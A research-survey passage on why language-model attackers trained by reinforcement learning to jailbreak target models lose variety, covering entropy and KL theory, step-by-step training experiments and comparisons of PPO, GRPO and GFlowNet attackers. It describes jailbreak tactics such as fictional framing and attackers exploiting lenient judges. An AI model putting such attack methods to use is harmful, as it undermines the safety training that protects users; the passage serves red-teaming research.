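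The entropy bonus gives every token in a text equal weight. Suppose an attack has 50 tokens, and one early word decides which of two equally likely strategies follows. That word contributes 0.69 nats of entropy, the same as a choice between two equally likely synonyms anywhere else in the attack. If the attacker drops one strategy, it can recover the lost bonus by making the other 49 tokens slightly less predictable, by 0.014 nats each. Training for reward favors this exchange, because changing a synonym seldom affects whether an attack works, while changing the strategy often does. This may partly explain why some attackers trained with an entropy bonus still repeat a strategy in new words.

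The weight of the entropy bonus is also hard to set. In Cui and colleagues' tests, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over other methods. An ordinary KL penalty also kept entropy stable, but lowered accuracy. Stable entropy does not necessarily keep outcomes varied. In Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment, GRPO with an entropy bonus still sent nearly every sample to the same one of two equally good endpoints.

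Image generators provide an extreme case. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied flow-matching models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. During reinforcement learning, each step is a random draw from a bell curve. The model chooses the centre of the curve, and a preset schedule fixes its width. Entropy depends only on the width:

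H = (d/2) · [1 + ln(2πv)]

Here d is the number of dimensions, v is the variance set by the schedule, and π is the constant, about 3.14. Training cannot change this entropy. Tan and colleagues confirmed that entropy stayed nearly constant while the pictures became more alike, both in pixels and in the features that the reward model uses.

This is because training can move all the centres towards similar pictures. A language model, by contrast, sets the spread of its own token probabilities, so its entropy can and does fall. But in both cases, randomness in the individual steps is distinct from variety in the finished work. When Tan and colleagues instead measured entropy on features of the picture, it tracked the loss of diversity and followed a curve of the same form as Cui and colleagues'. For an attacker, the equivalent would be entropy over types of attack.

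### Narrowing in mathematics and programming

Work on reasoning models often measures narrowing by comparing single-attempt accuracy with many-attempt accuracy, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, so that in 16 tries it solves almost all of them. If training leaves it always solving six problems and never solving the other four, its single-attempt accuracy doubles from 30% to 60%, but the share it solves in 16 tries falls to 60%.

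Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that this pattern is frequent, and that many-attempt accuracy often falls below the untrained model's. They tested Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. They blame reverse KL for narrowing the policy, and say that training without any penalty also lacks a safeguard against narrowing. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, improved both single-attempt and many-attempt accuracy over GRPO.

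This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that a forward penalty does not make a policy cover every good answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues estimate the divergence from texts that the untrained model wrote, so training still includes solutions that the policy has stopped producing. That can help even if the optimal distribution is no more uniform. Many-attempt accuracy also does not detect collapse among successes, since a model that solves each problem the same way on every attempt scores perfectly. It is a better measure of how many harmful goals an attacker can achieve than of how many ways it can achieve them.

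In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, published in October, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group solutions into a strategy when an update that makes one more likely also makes the others more likely, and when all of them respond alike to updates from other solutions. To test whether these groups make sense to people, they had another model label correct solutions to mathematics problems by method. Solutions with the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions with different methods, which were nearly independent or worked against each other.

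Huang, Xu and Li then trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty. In all five set-ups, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. To explain the drop, they prove that, under conditions on the learning rate, clipping range and text length, GRPO and its variants soon put nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy, even with clipping. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate. They separately prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty fails when the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. This result is the odds formula applied to strategies.

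In their remedy, another model lists several methods for each problem before training. The policy then tries every method, and an extra term keeps any one of them from outgrowing the rest. Accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with strong alternatives. This supports the view that sampling contributes to collapse, because the list brings back methods that the policy might no longer try on its own. An attacker could be trained the same way on a list of attack types, but the list would need a source and would not include unknown attacks.

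### What carries over to attackers

The covariance formula applies to any softmax policy, and clipping works the same way in attacker training as in training on mathematics. Four differences between the two settings limit what else carries over.

Once a model solves a mathematics problem reliably, the updates on that problem stop. Cui and colleagues also dropped from training any group of answers that were all correct or all wrong. An attacker's updates rarely stop in this way, because the target model's replies vary and some judges give graded scores, which create reward gaps even among successful attacks.

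The more important difference may be that an attacker can use the same attack for every goal. Huang, Xu and Li's second theorem assumes that the answer to one problem is rarely the answer to another. A mathematics model that collapses therefore loses accuracy, which is how they noticed the problem. If one attack works for every goal, this assumption fails and a collapsed attacker keeps its high success rate, so researchers can't detect the collapse from the success rate.

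The same entropy can also reflect different amounts of variety, depending on the prompts. With one fixed prompt, all variety has to come from random sampling, so zero next-token entropy means a single attack. An attacker given 96 goals could have zero entropy and either write a different attack for each goal or use one template for all of them. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work that names the variety of the training data as one of the factors governing entropy, along with the clipping range and the number of updates on each batch. Fixed-prompt attackers have the least varied training data possible, so entropy results from training on thousands of mathematics problems may understate how fast these attackers lose variety.

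Finally, developers may retrain the target model while the attacker learns, whereas the right answer to a mathematics problem never changes. If the attacker's most common attack then stops working, its advantage and the covariance both turn negative, and entropy should rise. This recovery depends on the attacker still sampling another attack that works. If the most common attack makes up 99% of the output and a single alternative the other 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain only the most common attack. Every attack in such a group now fails, so GRPO learns nothing from it.

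## A training loop recorded step by step to find where variety is lost

Three 2026 studies by researchers at Microsoft recorded the loss of variety directly, in attackers trained with GRPO.

### Two entropy remedies that left the tactic unchanged

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B to attack OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, scoring each reply for how fully it served the harmful goal, and each attack for staying on the goal, following the strategy in the attacker's instructions and reading fluently. After 200 training steps, the attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel, and only the phrasing varied.

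The attacker's token entropy fell steadily during training, so they tried two ways of holding it up. One was an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker settles on its strategy. The other was the entropy-flow method from *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR*, which estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy and rescales the two groups until they cancel. They then compared three attackers that differed only in the remedy:

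| Remedy | Final token entropy | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU (0 to 1) | Embedding distance within a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Entropy-flow method | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The entropy-flow method kept entropy steady but had little to correct, and the attacker continued to write about novels. The entropy bonus on the opening words produced documentaries, training courses and consultants as well as novels, but every version wrapped the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Raising the bonus weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made entropy rise out of control, and the text became incoherent. Aiming the bonus at the opening words did not solve the problem that entropy bonuses have with synonyms, because an attacker can vary its opening and still use one tactic.

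Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward drives the collapse, because it favours whichever framing works most reliably and gives the attacker no reason to try another. They also rewarded the attacker for following one prescribed strategy, which may have added to the collapse. They suggest varying the instructions but did not test this. They compared the trained attackers only with each other, so their figures do not show how much variety training removed.

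### How Tava measures lost variety

Tava recorded a training loop step by step to find where variety is lost, again with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker. The target model was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and the judge was a public classifier from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark. The target model always chose its most likely next token, so each version of it always gave the same reply to the same attack. After every second attacker update, the target model was also trained on up to 64 successful attacks to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given.

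After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 goals that it never trained on. The share of diversity retained is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. For example, if the average distance fell from 0.20 before training to 0.10 afterwards, the share retained would be 0.5.

Diversity did not decline steadily in the three runs that ended at 61–63%. In two of them, it initially rose, to 1.41 times its starting value after one update and 1.66 times after two. It first fell below 0.75 between updates 10 and 12.

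A program sorted the successful attacks into seven tactics by comparing their embeddings with short descriptions. Requests to put the harmful content into another format, such as a summary or a translation, fell from 65% of the untrained attacker's 20 successes to 16% of successes in the last three updates. Fictional and hypothetical framing rose from none to 63%. Its share varied between runs, making up 79% of successes in one run's final update, 63% in another's and 32% in the third's, where four tactics shared the successes fairly evenly. Tava decided to end training after seeing diversity fall clearly below 0.75 in all three runs, so the final figures look somewhat firmer than they are.

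### Three arms and six possible causes

Tava's follow-up experiment was designed to find where in the loop variety is first lost. Its three versions, or arms, started from the same models with the same random seed and ran for 24 iterations. In the co-trained arm, the target model learned as before. In the frozen arm, it never changed. In the half-rate arm, it learned, but the attacker's learning rate was halved. The table gives the diversity each attacker retained and the share of its attacks that succeeded against the untrained target model. That share was 4.3% before training.

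| Arm | Diversity, iteration 12 | Diversity, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| Frozen target model | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16.3% | 53.4% |

An attacker could succeed without losing variety. At iteration 8, the co-trained attacker could achieve 24 of the 26 goals within eight tries, and its attacks were still slightly more varied than before training.

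Every figure in the table comes from a single-author preprint that used one run per arm, one judge and one embedding model. Tava chose two measurements in advance, the change in diversity by iteration 12 and the slope of diversity from iteration 3 to 12. The results after iteration 12 and the records of individual attacks are exploratory, and nobody has checked the judge's decisions by hand.

Tava worked out what the records should contain if each of six candidates were the main cause:

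| Possible cause | Expected if it were the main cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The target model adapts and leaves fewer attacks that work | Less narrowing with a frozen target model | Delays narrowing, but narrowing happens without it |
| Some attacks succeed more often for reasons unrelated to training | The same kinds of attack keep winning, even with a frozen target model | Present in every arm, source unknown |
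| The reward reinforces whatever succeeded | Successes less varied than attacks in general, and growing in share | Fits the records, but lacks a direct test |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | Selected attacks less varied than the rest | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | No narrowing when all updates are small | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The diversity measure misleads | The loss disappears after allowing for length | Explains part of the loss |

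The limit of 512 attacks was the easiest to dismiss as a cause of lost variety. The program drew the 512 at random from the roughly 1,170 to 1,490 attacks per iteration with a non-zero advantage, and they were 98–101% as varied as all valid attacks on the same goals.

Longer attacks explain only part of the measured loss of variety. Attacks grew from an average of 221 characters to between 311 and 418, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the diversity retained at iteration 24 rose to 0.68 in the co-trained arm, 0.57 in the frozen arm and 0.84 in the half-rate arm. Length therefore accounts for about half of the half-rate arm's loss and much less of the frozen arm's. These adjusted figures are rough because most pairs fell into the longest length band.

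A count of shared three-word sequences did not reflect the loss of variety, staying within 4% of its first value in every arm. Attacks on the same goal shared few exact phrases even when they had become nearly the same attack. Attacks on different goals also converged, and their average distance fell from 0.232 to 0.136 in the co-trained arm and to 0.124 in the frozen arm.

### Why a frozen target model sped narrowing up

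When the target model was frozen, the attacker lost half its diversity by iteration 12, compared with 11% when the two models were trained together. If the narrowing came from the target learning to block one attack after another, freezing it should have preserved variety.

A likely reason is that the same attacks keep earning reward against a frozen target model, so each update pushes the attacker in the same direction. A target model that keeps learning is trained to refuse the attacker's recent successes, which should lower the reward for the leading attack just as it takes over. *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red Teaming Large Language Model* describes a method that does this deliberately by withholding the reward for prompts the attacker has already found, so that it must keep looking for new ones.

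One of Tava's measurements does not fit this account, which predicts that attacks resembling earlier winners will lose some of their lead after the target model has trained on those winners. In the co-trained arm, their lead was 14.1 percentage points right after a target update and 12.7 points otherwise, and the uncertainty interval excludes a drop of more than about 3 points. The updates may have slowed narrowing in some other way, or part of the difference between the arms may be due to chance.

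Chance could explain much of the gap between the co-trained and frozen arms. Their settings were identical until the first target update, which came after iteration 2, yet by then one had retained 0.915 of its diversity and the other 1.074. The frozen attacker's first update also moved it much further from the reference model than the co-trained attacker's did. And the co-trained arm was unusually varied at iteration 12, when the three earlier runs had retained 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. Tava notes that the frozen arm's 0.496 is three standard deviations below the mean of the four runs with a learning target model. But with only four runs to estimate that spread, another such run would land at least that far from the mean about one time in thirteen. The frozen arm probably did narrow faster, but by less than the table suggests.

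By iteration 24, the gap between the two arms had shrunk to 0.033, well within the uncertainty. In each late update, the co-trained target model favoured the desired reply more strongly than the untrained model did on all of the last 20 training pairs. Yet 57–65% of the attacker's training attacks still succeeded against it, so it seems to have learned to refuse particular attacks without learning to resist the pattern behind them. Each target update took only about 12 optimisation steps, and heavier training might have given a different result.

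Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about adaptation in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They trained one model to play both attacker and target, each role learning continually from the other's latest behaviour. An attacker trained against a fixed target converged on a few patterns, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its starting requests were quite different. Attacks from the self-play attacker were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. In a talk on this work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a co-author said that self-play resolves the loss of diversity.

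The 17.8% advantage in diversity could mean that co-training prevents the collapse or only delays it. In Tava's experiment, the attacker in the co-trained arm had 80% more diversity than the one in the frozen arm at iteration 12, but only 6% more at iteration 24. But Liu and colleagues' target model was updated far more often than Tava's, which may be why its attacker stayed more varied.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their target model in alternation with the attacker, ten steps at a time, and still report that the attacker collapsed. The target's failures on HarmBench attacks fell from 18.8% to 4.7% when it trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker. Its failures on "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of attacks that people had shared online, fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspect this drop was smaller because the training attacks were narrow.

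OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained against a collection of target models at once. OpenAI says the attacker had to find more diverse attacks as the targets became more robust, but it published no diversity measurements. Training against several models may itself help, because an attack that depends on one model's weakness gets less reward.

### What the halved learning rate shows

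At iteration 12, the half-rate attacker had kept 99.5% of its diversity, but only 16% of its attacks worked, against 50% in the co-trained arm. Tava also compared checkpoints at which 40–50% of attacks succeeded. There, the half-rate attacker had kept 75% of its diversity on average, the co-trained one 93% and the frozen one 68%. Each average covers at most four checkpoints, but there is no sign that smaller steps preserve more variety at the same success rate.

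By the ratio equation, 24 half-size updates should take an attacker about as far as 12 full-size ones, and the results roughly agree. After 24 updates, the half-rate attacker had retained 0.705 of its diversity and succeeded 53% of the time. After 12 updates at the full rate, the three earlier runs had retained between 0.70 and 0.76 of theirs, and the co-trained arm succeeded 50% of the time, though its diversity did not fit this pattern.

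The half-rate arm also shows that an attacker can narrow without large updates. Its estimated divergence from the reference model never went above about 4, yet it lost 30% of its diversity. The estimate stayed below 3 at most iterations in every arm, but it spiked to 192 and then 2,562 in the frozen arm's first two iterations, and to 390 and 979 in the co-trained arm. Large early updates may still have made the other attackers narrow sooner, because the arm with the biggest spikes narrowed first and the arm with none narrowed last. The half-rate arm's diversity was flat over its last four iterations, but it is unclear whether it had stopped narrowing.

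### Successful attacks are more alike than attacks in general

Tava places the loss of variety between the judge's score and the attacker's next attacks. The first evidence comes from the three earlier runs, which contain 72 attacker updates in total. Before every update, the successful attacks on a goal were closer together than all valid attacks on the same goals, with 70–93% of the distance between them across the three runs. If success were unrelated to content, the successful attacks would be a random sample and, on average, as far apart as all valid attacks. The 72 comparisons come from only three attackers, each changing gradually, so they provide far fewer than 72 independent confirmations.

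The successes were already more alike at the first iteration, before the attacker had trained. Some kinds of attack therefore work better than others, regardless of training.

Tava also compared each new attack with its nearest neighbour among the previous iteration's attacks on the same goal. If that neighbour had succeeded, the new attack succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than if it had failed over iterations 2–12, and 10 to 14 points more often after that. The difference was about the same in all three arms. New attacks were also nearest to earlier successful attacks more often than expected by chance. In the co-trained arm's early iterations, 13.4% of new attacks had a successful attack as their nearest neighbour, compared with the 9.3% expected if successful and failed attacks were equally likely to be nearest. This is modest evidence that updates moved the attacker towards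 what had worked.

A takeover is easiest to see in the first four words of each attack. In the co-trained arm, the most common opening made up 7–16% of training attacks over iterations 7–11 and 83–88% over iterations 21–24. Its share ended at 80–92% in the frozen arm and 62–77% in the half-rate arm. Late in the co-trained arm, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, but the others still succeeded 52% of the time.

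The advantages changed as the ratio equation predicts for a leading attack. Over iterations 9–14 of the co-trained arm, attacks with the common opening had an average advantage of +0.07 to +0.28, and the rest were slightly below zero. From iteration 17, the opening's advantage was close to zero and the alternatives had fallen to between −0.12 and −0.18, so training was mostly lowering the probability of the alternatives. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so once an opening makes up 85% of attacks and the rest average −0.15, its average advantage can be only about +0.03.

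In the first three updates of the earlier runs, 45% to 66% of all positive advantage went to lone successes, where only one of the 16 attacks on a goal worked. By the last three updates, this share was below 8%. Variety kept falling over this period, so lone successes cannot be the whole explanation, but they may have determined which patterns became more common than others.

### Real differences in success and their amplification

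Two processes could produce this record. The attacker might be learning that some attacks work better, or the updates might be amplifying a small lead until the leading pattern dominates. Tava could not separate the two, partly because an attacker gets better at the pattern it repeats. A higher success rate late in training may therefore be partly a result of that dominance.

The theory of the optimal distribution gives a rough estimate of how much narrowing a real difference in reward would justify. Against the frozen target model, every text earns exactly 1 or 0, so the optimal attacker's attacks would be about as varied as the untrained attacker's successes. In the frozen arm, successes were between 79% and 92% as spread out as all attacks over the first 12 iterations, including the first. An optimal attacker should therefore have kept around 80 to 90% of its diversity, but the real one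 kept 52%. The estimate is loose because few goals had at least two early successes and those goals were probably easy, but the shortfall is large.

This does not prove that the updates amplified a small lead, because the calculation assumes an attacker that can pick out which texts will work. Tava's attackers could not, since a third or more of the frozen arm's training attacks were still failing at the end. If an attacker can only choose between broad patterns, the reward gap is much smaller. In the frozen arm's iterations 7–12, one opening worked 31% of the time and others worked 26% of the time, a gap of 0.05. At a KL weight of 0.005, the odds formula still favours the better opening by a further factor of 22,000. The objective alone would then favour one opening taking over, and the updates would only be moving the attacker toward that result.

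In the existing records, the most direct evidence that training amplifies winning tactics is weak. If it does, a tactic that is over-represented among successes should make up more of the next iteration's attacks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three earlier runs, and higher in the new arms, between 0.30 and 0.65. The tactic labels may be too coarse to catch the effect. In one earlier run, the mix of tactics became more even, but the average distance between attacks using the same tactic on the same goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130, so the narrowing occurred within tactics.

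Cui and colleagues' entropy-covariance law also makes amplification plausible, as Tava notes, but the study did not measure the attacker's entropy or test the law.

### Whether the judge prefers the winning pattern

The winning pattern might be ahead because of the judge, the content of the attacks or a weakness in the target model. A judge that is too lenient towards fiction would reward an attacker for getting the target to write a dark story with no usable information. The attacker would then specialise in stories, and its success rate would rise partly because of the judge's mistakes.

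Bullwinkel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each reply out of ten on how well it matched the intent of the goal (a), how harmful its content was (c) and how detailed it was (d). The reward was a · (c + d) / 200, so a reply with full marks for intent and detail but none for harm would earn 0.5 out of a possible 1. Requests for fiction tend to draw long, detailed replies, so they could earn much of the reward even when the replies contain little harmful content.

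Other evidence suggests that the preference for fictional framing is not a quirk of one judge. Fictional framing dominated in both groups of experiments, although one attacker trained on GPT-4.1's scores and the other on the HarmBench classifier's. When Bullwinkel and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier re-judge a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained on GPT-4.1's scores, it counted 79% of the attacks on GPT-4.1 as successful, so the attacker had not merely learned to get high scores from its training judge. The same attacker also succeeded on 69–78% of goals against three models it had never trained against, including Phi-4-mini. A weakness to fictional framing shared by many target models would explain all of these results.

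Two judges can share a bias, however, and both groups used Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker, so the agreement may also reflect what that model writes well. Tava suggests checking the decisions with a second judge and human readers, and replaying the same attacks against another target model. These checks would show whether the common opening's lead depends on the first judge or on Phi-4-mini, the original target.

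### The missing change to the reward

Tava's three arms varied the target model and the learning rate, and neither change prevented narrowing. No arm changed the reward, which the records suggest is a cause. Tava proposes altering the advantages within a group or adding a reward for attacks that differ from one another. If either change raised diversity without lowering the success rate, the success-only reward would be a cause that developers can fix. *CoFiBreak* (2026) trains an attacker with GRPO and adds rewards for rare strategies and for differences in content.

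A diversity bonus would show whether the reward can prevent collapse, but it would not separate a real difference in success from the amplification of that difference, because it works against both. Two other changes could separate them. The first is to apply Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling to openings. The better opening would keep its higher success rate but lose the extra credit that comes from being frequent, so if narrowing continued, the difference in success would be enough to cause it. The second is to have the program assign successes at random, at the same overall rate. No attack would then have a real lead, so any narrowing would have to come from the updates themselves.

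Recording how likely each attack in a fixed set was before and after every update would also help, and would take less work. Tava never did this, so it remains an assumption in this loop that a positive advantage makes an attack more likely. The whole account of reinforcement depends on that assumption.

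## Side-by-side comparisons of trained attackers

Tava left the reward and the training algorithm unchanged. Other researchers have varied both, usually to show that a new method finds more attacks than older ones. Their results can be used to test some of the explanations for collapse, but the people who ran the older methods were nearly always promoting a competing method.

### Early success and a reward for novelty

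Hong and colleagues proposed the explanation that later papers often repeat. The attacker is rewarded only for success, so once it has found a few prompts that work, the updates keep reinforcing them. The policy quickly becomes deterministic, always writing the same text, and never reaches other prompts that would work equally well.

They offered this as a conjecture, citing a textbook on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The textbook theory guarantees that at least one of the best policies is deterministic. Like the theorem of Lochab and colleagues, this result is compatible with collapse but does not show that training leads to it.

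They also pointed out that a policy can stay random and still repeat itself, because neither the reward nor the KL penalty encourages new prompts. To test both ideas, they started from plain PPO with a KL penalty on the film-review task and added three terms, separately and together. One was an entropy bonus. The other two were novelty rewards, which compare each prompt with those the attacker has already written during training, one by shared wording (Self-BLEU) and the other by embedding.

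The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and embedding diversity, but did not affect Self-BLEU diversity. The novelty rewards raised diversity, and all three terms together raised it most, with about the same success rate as the other versions. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, also helped, but much less than the full method.

An entropy bonus depends only on the policy's current token probabilities, while a novelty reward also depends on what the attacker wrote before. A successful attack therefore gets a smaller reward each time the attacker repeats it, which offsets the extra reinforcement that common attacks get. Each novelty reward had a weight of 1, and Hong and colleagues describe it as bounded on the same scale as the success reward. Complete repetition could therefore lower the total reward by up to 2 points, twice the reward for a success.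 The experiment shows that changing the reward can prevent much of the narrowing, but such a large incentive would probably work whether the narrowing came from the objective or from the updates.

Hong and colleagues also tested a bonus, which they attribute to *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, for variety in the target model's replies. The prompts were less varied than with the novelty rewards. Against Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model, eight of the nine prompts they printed from this attacker asked essentially the same sexual question, and Dolly answered it differently each time. An attacker can therefore earn this bonus without changing its prompt.

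However, this may not be a fair test of the original bonus, which rewarded differences among the prompts themselves.

The nine example prompts from plain PPO are just as repetitive, since eight ask for the difference between two groups of people. The nine from training with the novelty rewards are all worded differently, but at least five are about sex. Hong and colleagues chose these examples, so the prompts can only illustrate the pattern.

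Plain PPO did not always become repetitive. Against a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, its prompts stayed varied in meaning, but few drew highly toxic replies. This fits the idea that attackers start repeating themselves after they find prompts that work, because when few prompts work, training has little to reinforce.

### The same methods in three later papers

Three later papers tested similar attackers on newer target models. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 attackers against five targets. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker, as did Kwon and colleagues. All three papers first fine-tuned the attacker on known harmful prompts, then compared reinforcement learning with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which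 trains a policy to write each text with probability proportional to its reward.

The table gives attack success rates against the untouched target model. The judges were three successive versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

| Attacker | Lee and colleagues, Gemma 2B | Yun and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B | Kwon and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 90.3% | not tested |
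| PPO | not tested | not tested | 91.7% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0.0% | 66.1% | 36.8% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 90.7% | 93.8% |

REINFORCE shows the most extreme collapse. Lee and colleagues found that it ended up writing almost identical prompts. When they tried 1,024 of these prompts on ten models it had not trained against, the prompts succeeded 90.8% of the time on one model and never on the other nine. Near-identical prompts tend to succeed or fail together on a given model, whereas a varied set of attacks would usually give rates in between.

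Kwon and colleagues counted distinct attacks by taking 1,024 prompts from each attacker, keeping the successful ones and grouping those with similar embeddings. Their own method for training attackers is a modified GFlowNet.

| Attacker | Successful prompts out of 1,024 | Groups | Successes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | about 939 | 3 | 313 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | about 376 | 4 | 94 |
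| GFlowNet | about 960 | 18 | 54 |
| Modified GFlowNet | about 948 | 134 | 7 |

Three of these attackers succeeded at nearly the same rate, so a trade-off with success rate can't explain the difference in variety. Neither can a shortage of working attacks, because at least 134 groups of attacks worked on the same target model. PPO's three groups may still have scored slightly higher because of the judge or the target model. Counting successes above a threshold would not show this, and even slight differences in score matter when β is small.

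The number of groups also can't exceed the number of successes. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that other researchers had trained with GRPO against eight models, succeeded only about 75 times out of 1,024, and its successes fell into about 75 groups. Its successful attacks were almost all different, but it had trained against other targets, so it was not a matched comparison with PPO.

The success rates for PPO with novelty rewards, 66.1% and 36.8%, come from the same attacker model and the same target. The judge versions differed, but the larger problem is probably variation between training runs. Yun and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 47 percentage points over three runs, which would result from one run at almost zero and two at about 99%. The average of such runs is far from the result of any of them. If one run in three fails this way, about 30% of three-run comparisons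 will include no failures, and the method will look reliable.

### One target model, 196 successes or none

The same method can also succeed in one study and fail in another. Hong and colleagues reported that their novelty-rewarded attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model trained to avoid them. Lee and colleagues used PPO with novelty rewards to train an attacker against the same model and found no successful prompts.

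The judges differed, and the examples in Hong and colleagues' paper suggest that their judge, a classifier, made mistakes. In one, the attacker asks how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, and the target politely replies that cats can't be friends with humans. Another question is about playing college football. The replies are odd, and some are wrong, but they are not toxic in any ordinary sense. Many of the 196 prompts may therefore exploit the classifier's mistakes.

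Novelty rewards could make this problem worse because they encourage the attacker to keep trying unfamiliar prompts, where a classifier may be least reliable. A high diversity score would then partly measure how many kinds of mistakes the classifier makes.

Lee and colleagues' PPO attacker also did not collapse. Its prompts were more varied than those of an attacker retrained on the GFlowNet's prompts, with an average embedding distance of 0.85 compared with 0.68. But the PPO attacker never succeeded, while the retrained attacker succeeded 62.7% of the time. If nothing succeeds, the novelty reward is almost the only signal left, and the attacker learns to write varied harmless text.

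### Varied wording, same subject

Yun and colleagues found that prompts could have a high average embedding distance and still be mostly about one kind of harm, so they used Llama Guard to sort each prompt into one of 11 hazard categories or a twelfth for harmless prompts. Their measure, categorical distance, is the probability that two prompts drawn at random belong to different categories. An attacker that stays in one category scores 0, and one that divides its prompts evenly among six categories scores about 0.83.

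Against the Qwen target model, the printed prompts from each older method stayed within a single category:

- All six REINFORCE prompts asked how to get into a secure computer network, in only two wordings.
- PPO with novelty rewards also stayed with network attacks, but changed the type of weakness or attack.
- The GFlowNet asked how to find out where someone lives, each time about a different person.

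These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show what share of each attacker's output fell into one category. But in Yun and colleagues' plots of the full output, PPO with novelty rewards and the GFlowNet also had fairly high embedding distances and did poorly on categorical distance.

The PPO result explains how a novelty reward can fail. Changing the type of network attack changes the words and shifts the embedding, so the attacker earns some of the reward without leaving the subject. Consistent with this, Kwon and colleagues found that adding novelty rewards raised the number of groups only from 3 to 4, while success fell from 91.7% to 36.8%. With standard deviations of 1 and 3 groups, the increase in groups could easily be chance.

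PISmith and RL-Hammer, the prompt-injection attackers in *PIPETTE*, kept rewording the same few tactics, while Yun and colleagues found attackers that repeated a subject. Yun's attackers chose their own subjects and had only 20 tokens per prompt, which left little room for an elaborate tactic such as a fictional frame, so most of them simply asked for something harmful. An attacker could get a high categorical distance by covering all 11 categories, even if it used the same plain question form each time. Tava's attackers had the opposite problem, because their goals fixed the subject and a shared opening came to dominate.

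Measuring variety by category label can also reward harmless prompts. Yun and colleagues print prompts in six categories from the most varied attacker in their paper, and one of the prompts asks for the standard treatment for tetanus. Llama Guard classifies it as specialised advice. The prompt teaches a tester nothing about how to make a model misbehave, but it raises the categorical distance as much as a serious attack would.

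### Sampling in proportion to reward

GFlowNets can test the theory because they do not maximise the reward. They train the policy towards π(x) = R(x)/Z, where R is a positive reward and Z is its sum over all texts, by reducing the squared error (ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x))². If an attack should make up 1% of the output but makes up 50%, the update lowers its probability even though it works. With R equal to the judge's score, attacks scoring 1.0 and 0.9 should appear in a ratio of about 1.1 to 1, whatever their starting odds, whereas maximising expected reward would drop the weaker one. But Yun and colleagues set R(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β), so their target is π*, the optimal distribution under a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues use a similar form and note that GFlowNets are equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning when the output is a sequence. If the objective alone caused collapse,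 a GFlowNet and a KL-penalised attacker with the same r, β and reference model should end up equally varied, and any gap would have to come from how they train.

Kwon and colleagues tested parts of this by changing only R in training, both for a standard GFlowNet, which has to learn an estimate of Z, and for a version that compares pairs of attacks so that Z cancels. The table shows the number of distinct successful attacks.

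| Reward R | Standard GFlowNet | Pairwise version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's score times the reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Judge's score, if the whole text is likely enough | 65 | 78 |
| Judge's score, if its least likely tokens are likely enough | 67 | 108 |

Both versions produced gibberish when trained on the judge's score alone, which the classifier sometimes scores above zero. Multiplying the score by the reference probability fixed this but kept the attacks close to what the reference model already preferred. Using the reference model only as a pass-or-fail test for fluency produced roughly four to five times as many distinct attacks. The odds formula predicts this, because the product preserves the reference model's odds between equally good attacks, while the fluency test makes them equally likely if both pass. The reference model therefore accounts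 for part of the narrowness, even when training doesn't maximise reward.

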